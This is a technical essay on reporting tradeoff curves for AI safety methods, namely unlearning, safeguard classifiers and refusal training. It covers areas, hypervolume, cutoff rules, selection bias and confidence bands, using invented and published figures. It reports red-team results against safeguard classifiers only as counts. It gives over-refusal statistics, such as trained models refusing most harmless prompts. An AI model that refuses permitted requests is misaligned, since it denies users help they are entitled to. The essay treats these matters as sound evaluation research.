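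Privacy researchers could settle on the left end of the curve because they largely agree that an attack poses little danger if its accusations are often wrong. Developers who use unlearning have no such agreement about how much retention they can give up. It would suit them better to publish the curve and report removal at a few stated losses of retention than to all use the same extreme point.

### Areas in unlearning papers

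Some unlearning papers already report the area under the tradeoff curve. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings, which took roughly 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, and summarised each method's frontier in one number per test. They rescaled forgetting so that the original model scores 0 and the target scores 1. The target is either a model retrained without the data or a known value, such as the score from guessing. They measured usefulness as a share of the original model's. The area is 1 if a method reaches the target with no loss of usefulness, and 0 if it forgets nothing.

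Their method, PINT, averaged 0.95 over the tests, and no rival got above 0.90. The average doesn't show where this lead comes from. PINT was the best or within 1% of the best on six of the eight tests. Its largest lead was on a test where the model has to forget random noise added to its training data. There PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91% of the model's usefulness, while the best rival kept 63%.

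The scaling rules also affect these results. Shkabrii and colleagues count any usefulness above the original model's as 100%. Without this cap, two rival methods would have scored higher on the TOFU questions, because they raised usefulness above the original level by training on answers that also appear in the test. The cap seems right for comparing unlearning methods, but it does change the areas. The paper's opening chart rescales the areas again, so that the best method on each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This makes differences easier to see, but the gap between best and worst looks the same on every test, however small it actually is.

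The areas also need error ranges. The paper that introduced *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, notes that researchers often compare AUCs without a proper statistical test. The same small difference can be convincing or meaningless, depending on the sample size and how closely the two curves are related. Shkabrii and colleagues used only one random seed per setting, so small differences between their areas may be due to chance.

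In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report the area under each method's frontier for several ranges of the retain score. Their method uses reinforcement learning to make a model refuse questions about a chosen person while still answering similar questions about other people. They set a floor for the retain score, discard every point below it, draw each method's frontier through the remaining points and measure the area under it. They repeat this for floors between 0.4 and 0.7, and consider models below 0.4 to have collapsed. RULE had the largest area at every floor.

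The areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO fell to zero once the floor on the retain score reached 0.6. This is hard to interpret, because the paper's main results for the same benchmark give them retain scores of 0.798 and 0.765, above all four floors. Those results may come from different runs, or too few points may have passed the floor, since a single point has no area under it. Every run starts from the original model, which has a retain score of 0.876, so a curve that includes the starting point should rarely have an area of exactly zero.

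The highest floor also happens to suit RULE. Its three finished versions have retain scores of 0.739, 0.737 and 0.642, so a floor of 0.75 would have excluded them all, though earlier checkpoints might still have qualified. RULE forgets more than its rivals, with forget scores between 0.226 and 0.277 against 0.401 for SimNPO, so its lead may well be justified for most users. But a developer who needs a retain score of 0.75 would have to look at the curve, because none of the four areas shows which method is best at that level.

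Other summaries use one operating point per method, so they can't correct for a poor choice of point. The headline score in *Learning What to Forget* rewards forgetting only to the extent that it doesn't come from damage to the retain set. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) rejects simple averages and introduces a Pareto Dominance Ratio to measure how far one method beats others on several goals at once. But the researchers had already picked each method's learning rate based only on which gave the best forgetting. The ratio therefore compares methods near the strong end of their ranges, where the advantage of gentler methods doesn't show.

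### Hypervolume for two or more axes

With three or more axes there is no single curve to integrate, so researchers usually use the hypervolume instead. Shkabrii and colleagues, who use its two-axis form, trace it to a 1999 paper by Zitzler and Thiele. Researchers choose a reference point worse than anything they would count as a success. With two axes, the reference point and each operating point are opposite corners of a rectangle. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. With three axes, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

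A dominated point adds nothing to the hypervolume, because its rectangle lies inside another point's rectangle. A new nondominated point increases the hypervolume if it beats the reference point on every axis. So if one method's points dominate all of another's, the first method's hypervolume is at least as large. Hypervolume also doesn't require joining the points with straight lines, so untested settings add nothing to it.

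Method A's hypervolume is 645 with a reference point at 0% removal and a 12% loss. The best tested removal is 30% for losses from 1% to 3%, which contributes 2 × 30 = 60. It is 55% from 3% to 6%, which contributes 3 × 55 = 165, and 70% from 6% to 12%, which contributes 6 × 70 = 420. The setting at a 12% loss adds nothing because its loss is no better than the reference point's. The table repeats this calculation for other reference points.

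| Reference point | Hypervolume, A | Hypervolume, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% removed, 6% lost | **225** | 125 |
| 0% removed, 12% lost | **645** | 575 |
| 50% removed, 12% lost | 135 | **150** |
| 0% removed, 25% lost | 1,685 | **1,771** |

Moving the limit on losses changes the winner, as it did for the partial areas. The second and third rows have the same limit but different winners, because the third starts counting at 50% removal. That gives A no credit for its weak settings, which remove 30% of the target at very little loss. A developer who considers anything below 50% useless should prefer the third row, but one who values partial removal should prefer the second.

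A low reference point can also give credit to results that few people would accept. Shkabrii and colleagues effectively place theirs at zero usefulness, so a method that reaches the forgetting target with only 30% of the model's usefulness left still earns credit for that 30%. With three axes, the choice of reference point can greatly change the volume of a single result. If the reference point is zero on every axis, PALU's reported scores in the study by Qian and colleagues give a volume of 0.930 (forget quality) × 0.871 (robustness) × 0.499 (usefulness), or about 0.40. If the reference point for usefulness is 50%, the volume is zero, because PALU's usefulness score is just below that.

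Hypervolume also depends on how many settings are tested. If researchers had tried method A only at losses of 3% and 12%, its hypervolume in the last row would fall from 1,685 to 1,535, although the method itself is unchanged. Testing a new method at 30 settings and the other methods at five therefore gives the new one an advantage that comes only from the extra testing. In their test with random noise, Shkabrii and colleagues largely prevented this by giving every method nine runs and evaluating each run every 25 steps. On most of their other tests, the ranges and the number of tuned settings differed between methods.

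## Choosing the operating point and testing it fairly

A summary number can rank methods, but whoever releases a model still has to pick one setting. Most rules for picking it weigh both axes equally, set a limit on one of them, or assign an explicit penalty to each kind of error.

### Rules that weigh both axes equally

Equal weighting has several versions that can give widely different results, so it is less neutral than it sounds. This table describes an invented safeguard classifier that screens 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Bold marks the best value of each measure.

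| Cutoff | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Youden index | Distance from the perfect corner | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.40 | **0.71** |
| 0.7 | 75% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 13% | 0.72 | **0.20** | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 22% | **0.73** | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 45% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The Youden index, familiar from the depression studies, is highest at a cutoff of 0.3. The nearest-corner rule looks for the point on the ROC curve closest to the top left corner, where a classifier would make no errors:

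distance = √((1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)²)

It picks 0.5. F1 combines precision and recall and can be written in terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

It gives 0.9. The classifier therefore blocks 22%, 13% or 1% of harmless requests, depending on the rule. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) describes four such rules for medical tests and warns that they can give different cutoffs. Besides Youden and the nearest corner, one rule maximises the product of sensitivity and specificity, and another looks for a cutoff where both measures are close to the AUC.

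F1 also depends on the share of harmful requests in the test set. If half the requests in the example were harmful, F1 would be highest at a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.9. A developer who tunes F1 on a balanced test set will therefore block far too many requests in ordinary traffic, even as measured by F1.

### A limit on one axis

A developer can set a limit on one axis and do as well as possible on the other, instead of balancing the two. Matching methods at a minimum level of retention works this way. In the example, a developer who will block at most 5% of harmless requests would choose a cutoff of 0.7, and one who has to catch at least 90% of harmful requests would choose 0.3.

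The limit should depend on how common the target is. Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues studied COVID-19 antibody tests in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (2024). Early in the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a high specificity, such as 99.5%, because few people had been infected. If 1% of people have antibodies and the test misses none of them, a specificity of 95% gives about five false positives for every true positive. A specificity of 99.5% gives about one false positive for every two true positives.

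Such strict limits are hard to hit with little data. Pugh and colleagues had 445 samples without antibodies, so only about two should score above a cutoff with 99.5% specificity. They tried seven ways of estimating that cutoff for one of their tests and got values from 1.8 to 4.6. Two of these cutoffs differed by only 1.5 percentage points in measured specificity (97.8% and 99.3%), but the test detected 63% of the positive samples at the first and 27% at the second. A safeguard developer who aims to refuse 0.1% of harmless conversations has the same problem, because even 10,000 harmless test conversations would produce only about ten refusals, with a standard error of about three.

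A limit makes most sense when it is set externally, such as by a contract or regulation. If someone simply chose a round number, it is worth checking how a small change would affect the result. With the hypothetical unlearning method B, raising the limit on lost retention from 3% to 6% increases removal from 35% to 75%.

### Putting a cost on each error

Developers who can say how bad each kind of error is don't need a limit. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, and give each missed harmful request a cost of C_miss and each false alarm a cost of C_false. The average cost per request is

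cost = π × (1 − TPR) × C_miss + (1 − π) × FPR × C_false

Suppose the developer lowers the cutoff slightly, so that the true positive rate rises by ΔTPR and the false positive rate by ΔFPR. This saves π × ΔTPR × C_miss and adds (1 − π) × ΔFPR × C_false. Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger. At the best cutoff the two are equal, which gives

ΔTPR / ΔFPR = (1 − π)/π × C_false/C_miss

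The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which is typically steep where the cutoff is strict and flattens as the cutoff loosens. If harmful requests are rare or false alarms do a lot of damage, the required slope is high and the best cutoff is strict. If misses do great damage, the best cutoff allows more false alarms.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Required slope | Best cutoff in the example |
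|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Maximizing the Youden index always selects the point where the slope is 1. In this example, where one request in ten is harmful, this treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, it would treat a miss as 999 times as bad. A developer who considered a miss 20 times as bad would then need a slope of about 50 and should choose a threshold of 0.9, instead of the 0.3 that the same weighting gave when one request in ten was harmful.

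### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers can present such choices without assuming that everyone weighs the errors the same way by using decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they developed it because accuracy measures don't directly show whether a test has clinical value, and full analyses of costs and consequences are too unwieldy for routine use.

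The method requires only one number from the doctor or patient, the threshold probability p. This is the lowest probability of disease at which they would want treatment. As Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, explain, the threshold reveals how someone weighs the two errors. Treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease times the gain from treating an ill person exceeds the chance of no disease times the harm from treating a healthy one. At the threshold these are equal, so

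p/(1 − p) = harm/gain

Someone who would have a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below, accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. The harm of one unnecessary biopsy is then a ninth of the gain from finding a cancer. This ratio gives the weight of false positives in the net benefit of a test on n people:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and a perfect test has a net benefit equal to the share of people who are ill. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold p and compares the test with treating everyone and treating nobody. If one of these policies does better than the test at a patient's threshold, the patient doesn't need the test.

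Rousson and Zumbrunn give an example with 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, of whom 30% died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. A prediction model based on sex, age, weight, cholesterol and blood pressure beat both simple policies at thresholds from about 0.15 to 0.5. A model based on cholesterol alone beat them only from about 0.15 to 0.35.

*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, points out that the threshold both decides which patients count as positive and sets the weight of the false positives among them. Each point on a decision curve therefore uses the cutoff that suits a person with that threshold. Rousson and Zumbrunn also tested what happens if everyone has to use the cutoff with the highest Youden index. For the larger model, that cutoff was 0.306. It worked well for people whose own threshold was close to 0.306, but its net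 benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or no one as thresholds moved further away.

Net benefit can also resolve comparisons that the AUC can't. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate biopsy results, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The one with the higher AUC was partly miscalibrated, meaning its predicted risks didn't match how often men turned out to have cancer. A doctor can't tell from these facts which model would lead to better decisions, because the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Net benefit counts the consequences when a wrong predicted risk puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold.

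### The same rule for removal and retention

Unlearning has no patients to count, but readers can still score each operating point by their own priorities:

value = removal − w × retention lost

Here w is how many points of removal a reader would give up to keep one point of retention. The first section put the weight on removal instead, so a high w there corresponds to a low w here. The table gives the best setting of each invented method for four values of w.

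| w | Best value for A | Best value for B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58, at a 6% loss | 68, at a 12% loss | B |
| 5 | 40, at a 3% or 6% loss | 45, at a 6% loss | B |
| 8 | 31, at a 3% loss | 27, at a 6% loss | A |
| 15 | 15, at a 1% loss | 0, with the model untouched | A |

The switch comes at a w of about 6.7, where A's setting at a 3% loss and B's at a 6% loss are equally good. If the two papers had reported only their chosen points, 55% removed at a 3% loss for A and 92% removed at a 12% loss for B, the switch would seem to come at about 4.1. A reader with a w of 5 would then choose A, although a milder setting of B would have suited them better. With published curves, readers can use their own w to choose both a method and a setting.

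The untouched model always has a value of zero, as treating nobody does in a decision curve. When w is above 12.5, every setting of B is worse than the untouched model.

No value of w selects B's settings at a 1% or 3% loss. These settings lie below a straight line from the untouched model to the setting at a 6% loss, so one of those endpoints always scores at least as well. But a developer with a firm limit of 3% should use the 3% setting if B is the only method available. A paper that reports only the settings that win for some w would omit the result this developer needs.

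A constant w is also a simplification. Users might not notice the first 3% of lost retention but abandon the model after 15%. The right w depends on the scales of the axes too. Readers who disagree with the formula can replace it with their own if they have the points on the curve.

### Selection rules in recent papers

In their main filtering experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the highest F1 on held-out text, which they considered the fairest way to trade precision against recall. They chose it without using the finished models' exam scores, so luck in those scores can't have influenced the choice.

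F1 weights a missed medical token and a wrongly removed ordinary one equally, but their effects on the model may be very different. When Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold, their filter removed nearly all the medical text and much of the rest. They argue that a large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains, so that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter. Strict thresholds worked better for their larger models than for their smaller ones, but F1 does not account for model size.

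In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) considered only settings that reached at least 90% of the maximum forgetting in their search, then chose the one with the greatest usefulness. Their unlearning method, LOCUS, locates the parts of a model that matter most for answering hazardous questions and changes only those. They divided the WMDP questions into four parts, used three to build the intervention, and kept the fourth, 20% of the questions, for the final test. They fixed the selection rule and the chosen setting before using the test questions.

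The 90% rule avoids the most damaging settings when the last bit of forgetting does a lot of damage. But the setting it selects depends on how far the search went. Method A's strongest setting removes 90% of the target, so the rule requires at least 81%. The setting that removes 80% at a 12% loss falls just short, so the rule selects the one with a 25% loss. If the search had stopped at a 12% loss, the requirement would have been 72%, and the rule would have selected the setting with the 12% loss.

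LOCUS's published results include a similarly close call. In one experiment, Das and Roy varied the share of parameters that the method could change in a model that initially scored 62.1% on WMDP. With 1% of the parameters, accuracy fell to 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its usefulness. With 5%, accuracy fell to 38.8% and the model kept 91.8%. The milder setting has 89.7% of the stronger one's forgetting, so a difference of less than 0.1 points in accuracy would decide whether it qualifies. (Das and Roy used other scores for their selection, which may have differed from these.) They also vary the strength of every method, so they evidently know the limits of a single point. The methods were hard to tell apart at weak settings, and LOCUS's advantage in usefulness appeared mainly at strong ones.

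A third rule comes from Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, published in July. They tried to stop four models from presenting disinformation as credible, such as the narrative that NATO expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine. Their evaluation protocol is called LENS, for Level-based Evaluation of Narrative Suppression. It tests whether a model still endorses a narrative when a prompt asks for it directly, attributes it to commentators, or compares it with another explanation. To choose among checkpoints, they used a score called SCE:

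SCE = s × (1 − g)²

Here s is the share of the original endorsements that disappeared, and g is the share of answers that are now empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. If endorsements fall from 40 to 10 and 5 of 50 answers are unusable, s is 0.75, g is 0.10 and SCE is about 0.61. Squaring the last term penalises unusable answers more heavily, which is a value judgement.

SCE doesn't include performance on unrelated material. The next table shows the perplexity of four of the selected checkpoints on a fixed set of retained answers.

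| Model and narrative | SCE | Change in MMLU score | Retain perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, on the US and Taiwan | 0.98 | −1.0 points | 1.7 |
| Qwen, on NATO | 0.87 | −0.7 points | 1.4 |
| Lapa, on NATO | 0.93 | −2.0 points | 153 |
| TAIDE, on the US and Taiwan | 1.00 | −1.3 points | 220 |

TAIDE has a perfect score, yet the published figures imply that its retain perplexity rose from about 1.9 to 220. The score leaves out retain perplexity, so a rule that selects on it can't prevent such a rise. TAIDE's stable MMLU scores suggest that it hasn't lost its general knowledge, so part of the rise may come from a change in how it words its answers. Makovska and Fletcher mark such cases in their own results.

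They chose each checkpoint using only 15 answers, froze the choice, and then generated the full set of 150. Freezing the choice is good practice, but the 150 include those 15. If chance made the chosen checkpoint look 20 points better on the 15 than it really is, the final result is about 2 points too good. Leaving the 15 out of the final count would have removed this bias.

### Why the chosen checkpoint looks too good

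Picking the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates the result, as the resampled depression studies showed for cutoffs. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the measured score of each has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected checkpoint will look about 1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points better than it is. The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly.

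| Equally good candidates | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Checkpoints from one training run are usually not independent, because neighbouring ones are similar models and researchers test them on the same questions. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, only the part they don't share matters:

exaggeration = 1.54 × 2 × √(1 − ρ)

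For ten checkpoints, this is about 2.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.0 point at a correlation of 0.9. It is also smaller when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, since luck then affects the choice less.

Publishing the whole curve doesn't remove this bias. A reader who applies their own w to ten published points and picks the best one also selects partly on luck. The authors can't correct for this in advance because they don't know which point the reader will choose, but they can report how uncertain each point is.

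### Fresh questions, repeated runs and confidence bands

The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and report its score on another. The reported score is then right on average, however many settings the researchers tried, but it is less precise because the test is smaller. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 questions and 2.2 with 500. To use all the questions, researchers can choose on the first half and test on the second, then swap the halves and average the two results. If the two halves lead to different settings, the average describes the selection procedure rather than a single model.

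Repeating the chosen setting with new random seeds shows whether the training run was lucky, which fresh questions can't do. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the limited number of questions adds a standard error of 2. Averaging three runs on the same questions reduces the first error to 1.7 points but leaves the second unchanged, so the total is √(1.7² + 2²), or about 2.6 points.

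Das and Roy report averages and standard deviations over three seeds, which they note don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A fifth of WMDP's 3,668 questions is about 730, or around 245 per subject. At an accuracy near 40%, that gives a standard error of about 3 points for a typical subject. On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy to 38.9% and plain gradient ascent to 39.8%, so this difference means little. Das and Roy also warn against reading much into such small gaps.

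The difference in usefulness is much clearer. LOCUS kept 95.8% and gradient ascent 87.4%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.5. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives roughly 93.8% to 97.8% for LOCUS and 83.7% to 91.1% for gradient ascent. A third method, which alters the model's internal representations, kept 94.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Its interval overlaps with LOCUS's, and the difference of 1.8 points just misses significance in a standard t-test.

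On a tradeoff curve, such intervals form a confidence band. One way to draw it is by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a random sample of the test questions, with repeats allowed, as large as the original set.
2. Recalculate the scores of every setting from this sample, and redraw the curve.
3. Repeat this about a thousand times, then mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves at each level of retention.

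Every setting has to use the same sample in each round. Otherwise the band would leave out the errors that the settings share, and differences between them would look less certain than they are. Two methods compared on the same questions also have to share samples, and the band should show the difference between their curves. To include random variation between training runs, researchers need several runs for each setting, which they can align at equal levels of forgetting, as in the SCALPEL experiments.

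A band like this is valid for any single point chosen in advance, but not for the whole curve at once. If ten points have independent 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval misses its true value. A claim that one method is better everywhere therefore needs a wider band. With ten points, extending each interval from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors on each side is enough.

### The same search for every method

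Selection bias also makes comparisons unfair when one method is tried at more settings than another. If each score again has an independent standard error of 2 points, a new method tried at 50 settings would seem to beat an equally good rival tried at five by about 2 points. Testing the winners on fresh questions removes this false advantage, but not the real gains that come from more tuning. Das and Roy's 90% rule, for example, is stated only for LOCUS's own settings.

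In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2026, first posted in 2025), Shi and Wang tried to make image classifiers behave as if they had never seen a random tenth of their training pictures. Their method, MCU, finds a curved path between the parameters of the original model and those of a version already put through another unlearning method. Every point on the path is a usable model, and MCU selects the one whose accuracy is closest to a set of targets. Most rival methods produce only one final model, so Shi and Wang checked whether MCU's advantage came from having more models to choose from.

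To test this, Shi and Wang applied a similar search to the saved checkpoints of a rival method that trains on random labels. They scored each model by its average accuracy gap from a model retrained without the pictures, where lower is better. When the rival method had trained for too long, its best checkpoint scored 1.04 points, compared with 0.43 for MCU. When it had trained too briefly, no earlier checkpoint was better than the last one, and MCU reached 0.62. The extra choice therefore doesn't explain MCU's lead in these two cases.

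The check covered only one competing method, on one dataset and one type of network. Checkpoints also give a coarser choice than a continuous path, so saving them more often might have narrowed the gap. In the published pseudocode, the score that selects the model on the path includes accuracy on the test images, so the final test accuracy isn't an independent measurement. Selecting models on a separate set of images, with the same number of candidates for each method, would have made the comparison fairer.

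## Refusals, safeguard classifiers and steering

Unlearning and data filtering try to remove knowledge from a model. Safeguard classifiers, refusal training and steering leave the knowledge in place and change what users can get from the model, but they also have a strength setting and can be plotted on the same two axes.

| Intervention | Removal | Retention | Strength setting |
|---|---|---|---|
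| Safeguard classifier | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests let through | Cutoff |
| Refusal training | Harmful requests the model no longer carries out | Harmless requests it still answers | Training mix or training length |
| Steering | Change in the target behaviour | Fluency or general capability | Coefficient |

### Classifiers and rare harmful requests

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a safeguard classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

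Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly change that share, but lowering the false positive rate would, as the next table shows. The table's figures are calculated as if the classifier still caught 95% of harmful requests at every false positive rate, which is optimistic because a stricter cutoff usually misses more of them.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked, per million | Share of blocked requests that are harmless |
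|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 84% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 51% |

On an ordinary ROC plot, the last four rows fall within the leftmost 0.5% of the horizontal axis, where readers can't tell them apart. Authors should therefore plot this range on a logarithmic scale, as privacy researchers now do.

Anthropic's classifiers now flag a much smaller share of traffic than an early prototype did. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on the company's chatbot, and a later version that added only 0.38% to the refusal rate. The two were trained differently and covered different topics, so they aren't points on one curve. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its final system flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at least four fifths of those flags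 would be false alarms.

The same paper compares four systems, each at one cutoff. Testers tried to get past each system, and the table shows how many serious weaknesses they found.

| System | Weaknesses found | Per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads request and reply together | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
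| Final system | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

All three newer systems dominate the previous generation. The final system has the lowest rate of weaknesses but refuses more traffic than the two systems above it in the table, so it doesn't dominate them on these axes. Its lower rate could also easily be chance when compared with the two-step system, since testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the two-step one. Its clearest advantage is that it needs about an eighth of the computing. A curve for each system would show whether the final one is still more secure when both refuse 0.036% of traffic.

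### Where classifier curves cross

The *Iris Content Guard* study shows how much a ranking of classifiers can depend on the false positive rate. It tested classifiers on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 harmless requests. These are four of the classifiers.

| Model | F1 at its default setting | Caught at a 5% false positive rate | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
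| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

By F1, DeepSeek is almost as good as Iris and far better than GPT-OSS-Safeguard. At a 5% false positive rate it is the worst of the four. DeepSeek reasons about a request and then writes a verdict, and the researchers used the probability of that verdict as its score. Most of these scores are close to 0 or 1, so a cutoff strict enough to remove the false alarms also removes many correct detections. Iris Content Guard produces graded scores because its developers trained it to. (They also wrote the benchmark and the policy behind it, which may favour their model.)

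Even a 5% false positive rate is high when harms are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer would read about 640 harmless flagged requests for each harmful one. The rate on real traffic may well be lower, since the benchmark includes harmless requests chosen to be borderline. But the benchmark is too small to measure a rate of 0.1%, which would be fewer than two of its 1,716 harmless requests.

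Many test sets are even smaller. *BioFirewall* (2026), which evaluates biosecurity screening for AI agents that work on genome design, uses 362 harmless cases and notes that a cutoff at a 1% false positive rate depends on about four of them. A classifier with no false positives on 362 cases could still have an actual false positive rate of about 0.8%. But harmless requests are much easier to collect than harmful ones, because they make up almost all ordinary traffic.

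Testing on ordinary traffic isn't enough, however, because the harmless requests most likely to be wrongly flagged are those that resemble attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of the model it protects. Another was a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to judge each request. Both happened to miss 8.58% of short attack requests, so they can be compared at the same level of removal.

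| Classifier | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% |

The probe is better for security professionals but worse for everyone else. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 150 security questions, so the gap in the last column is about 11 questions. Kramár and colleagues chose the probe's cutoff using explicit weights, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times as bad as one on a security question. A company that sells to security teams would choose different weights, and it could find its own cutoff if it had separate curves for the two kinds of harmless request. Gemini answers only yes or no, so it gives a single operating point.

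Authors should also publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives behind each rate, so that readers can catch mistakes in the calculation. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked 21 operating points for guardrails on AI agents and found that the public code had interpolated the rates between cutoffs instead of counting errors. For one classifier, the code gave a false positive rate of 50%, but the classifier had flagged only 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%.

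### Refusal training has no cutoff

To get several operating points from refusal training, researchers have to vary the training examples or save intermediate checkpoints. They can then plot harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests the model carries out) against the share of harmless requests it refuses. Lower is better on both axes.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, made a similar plot for five models that can write Arabic, but plotted refusals of harmful requests instead of harmful compliance. They trained each model on several mixtures of helpful answers and refusals, then tested it on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. Another AI model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Here are the results for two of the models.

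| Refusals in the training mix | ALLaM: harmful refused | ALLaM: harmless refused | Qwen 7B: harmful refused | Qwen 7B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original model* | 86.2% | 19.4% | 69.9% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 92.4% | 17.7% | 92.0% | 18.8% |
| 20% | 94.7% | 25.8% | 95.8% | 27.8% |
| 30% | 94.7% | 28.1% | 96.0% | 30.6% |

When refusals made up 5% of its training data, ALLaM became both safer and more likely to answer harmless prompts. Raising the share from 20% to 30% made it no safer, and it answered fewer harmless prompts. Qwen's protection first rose by 22 points, while the share of harmless prompts it answered fell by about 10 points. The next 4-point rise in protection came with a further 12-point drop in harmless prompts answered. When the training data consisted only of refusals, three of the five models were refusing over 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps.

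Training length affects refusals less predictably than a cutoff does. On the mix with 30% refusals, ALLaM refused 39.9% of harmless prompts after 50 steps but 19.5% after 200, and its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 98.2% to 92.4%, so longer training weakened the intervention over that range. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data in three models and found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests, but that adding safety data sometimes made a model less safe. Each point on a refusal curve therefore needs a label giving its settings, because readers can't infer them from the order of the points.

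The automatic judge also makes errors. Zbib and colleagues had people check 300 replies. On a balanced part of that sample, the judge put the refusal rate at 82.0% for harmful prompts and 16.7% for harmless ones, while people put it at 76.7% and 23.3%. These errors are larger than many of the differences between the training mixes. In addition, some replies that don't refuse a harmful prompt are still harmless. Of 44 replies that didn't effectively refuse a harmful prompt, 25 gave harmful help, and the others were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections. Harmful compliance is therefore a better axis than refusal of harmful prompts, though it takes more work to judge.

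### What separate benchmarks hide

Many papers report harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests in separate tables, or leave out the second. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model against political manipulation, and its rate of unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the same checkpoint refused 74% of safe questions with alarming wording. ThinkSafe, the earlier method they built on, averaged 5.6% unsafe replies on those benchmarks and refused only 1.2% of the safe questions. A ranking by unsafe replies alone would still place it below the model trained against political manipulation.

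When the harmful questions come from one benchmark and the harmless ones from another, the two sets may differ in topic and difficulty as well as intent.

López-Ávila and colleagues address this problem with matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a topic but differ in what the user wants. They kept 1,539 pairs for testing. Adding similar pairs to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but also cut refusals of harmful prompts from 91.88% to 87.72%. The change gained about 29 points of retention and lost about 4 points of removal, which many developers would accept but some wouldn't.

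*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, compares ordinary refusal training with training that aims for the most helpful safe answer. In its controlled experiment, both models had the same architecture and amount of safety training. This isolates the effect of the method at that amount, but the comparison could still be unfair if one method needs less training than the other to reach its best tradeoff.

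### Steering curves need no retraining

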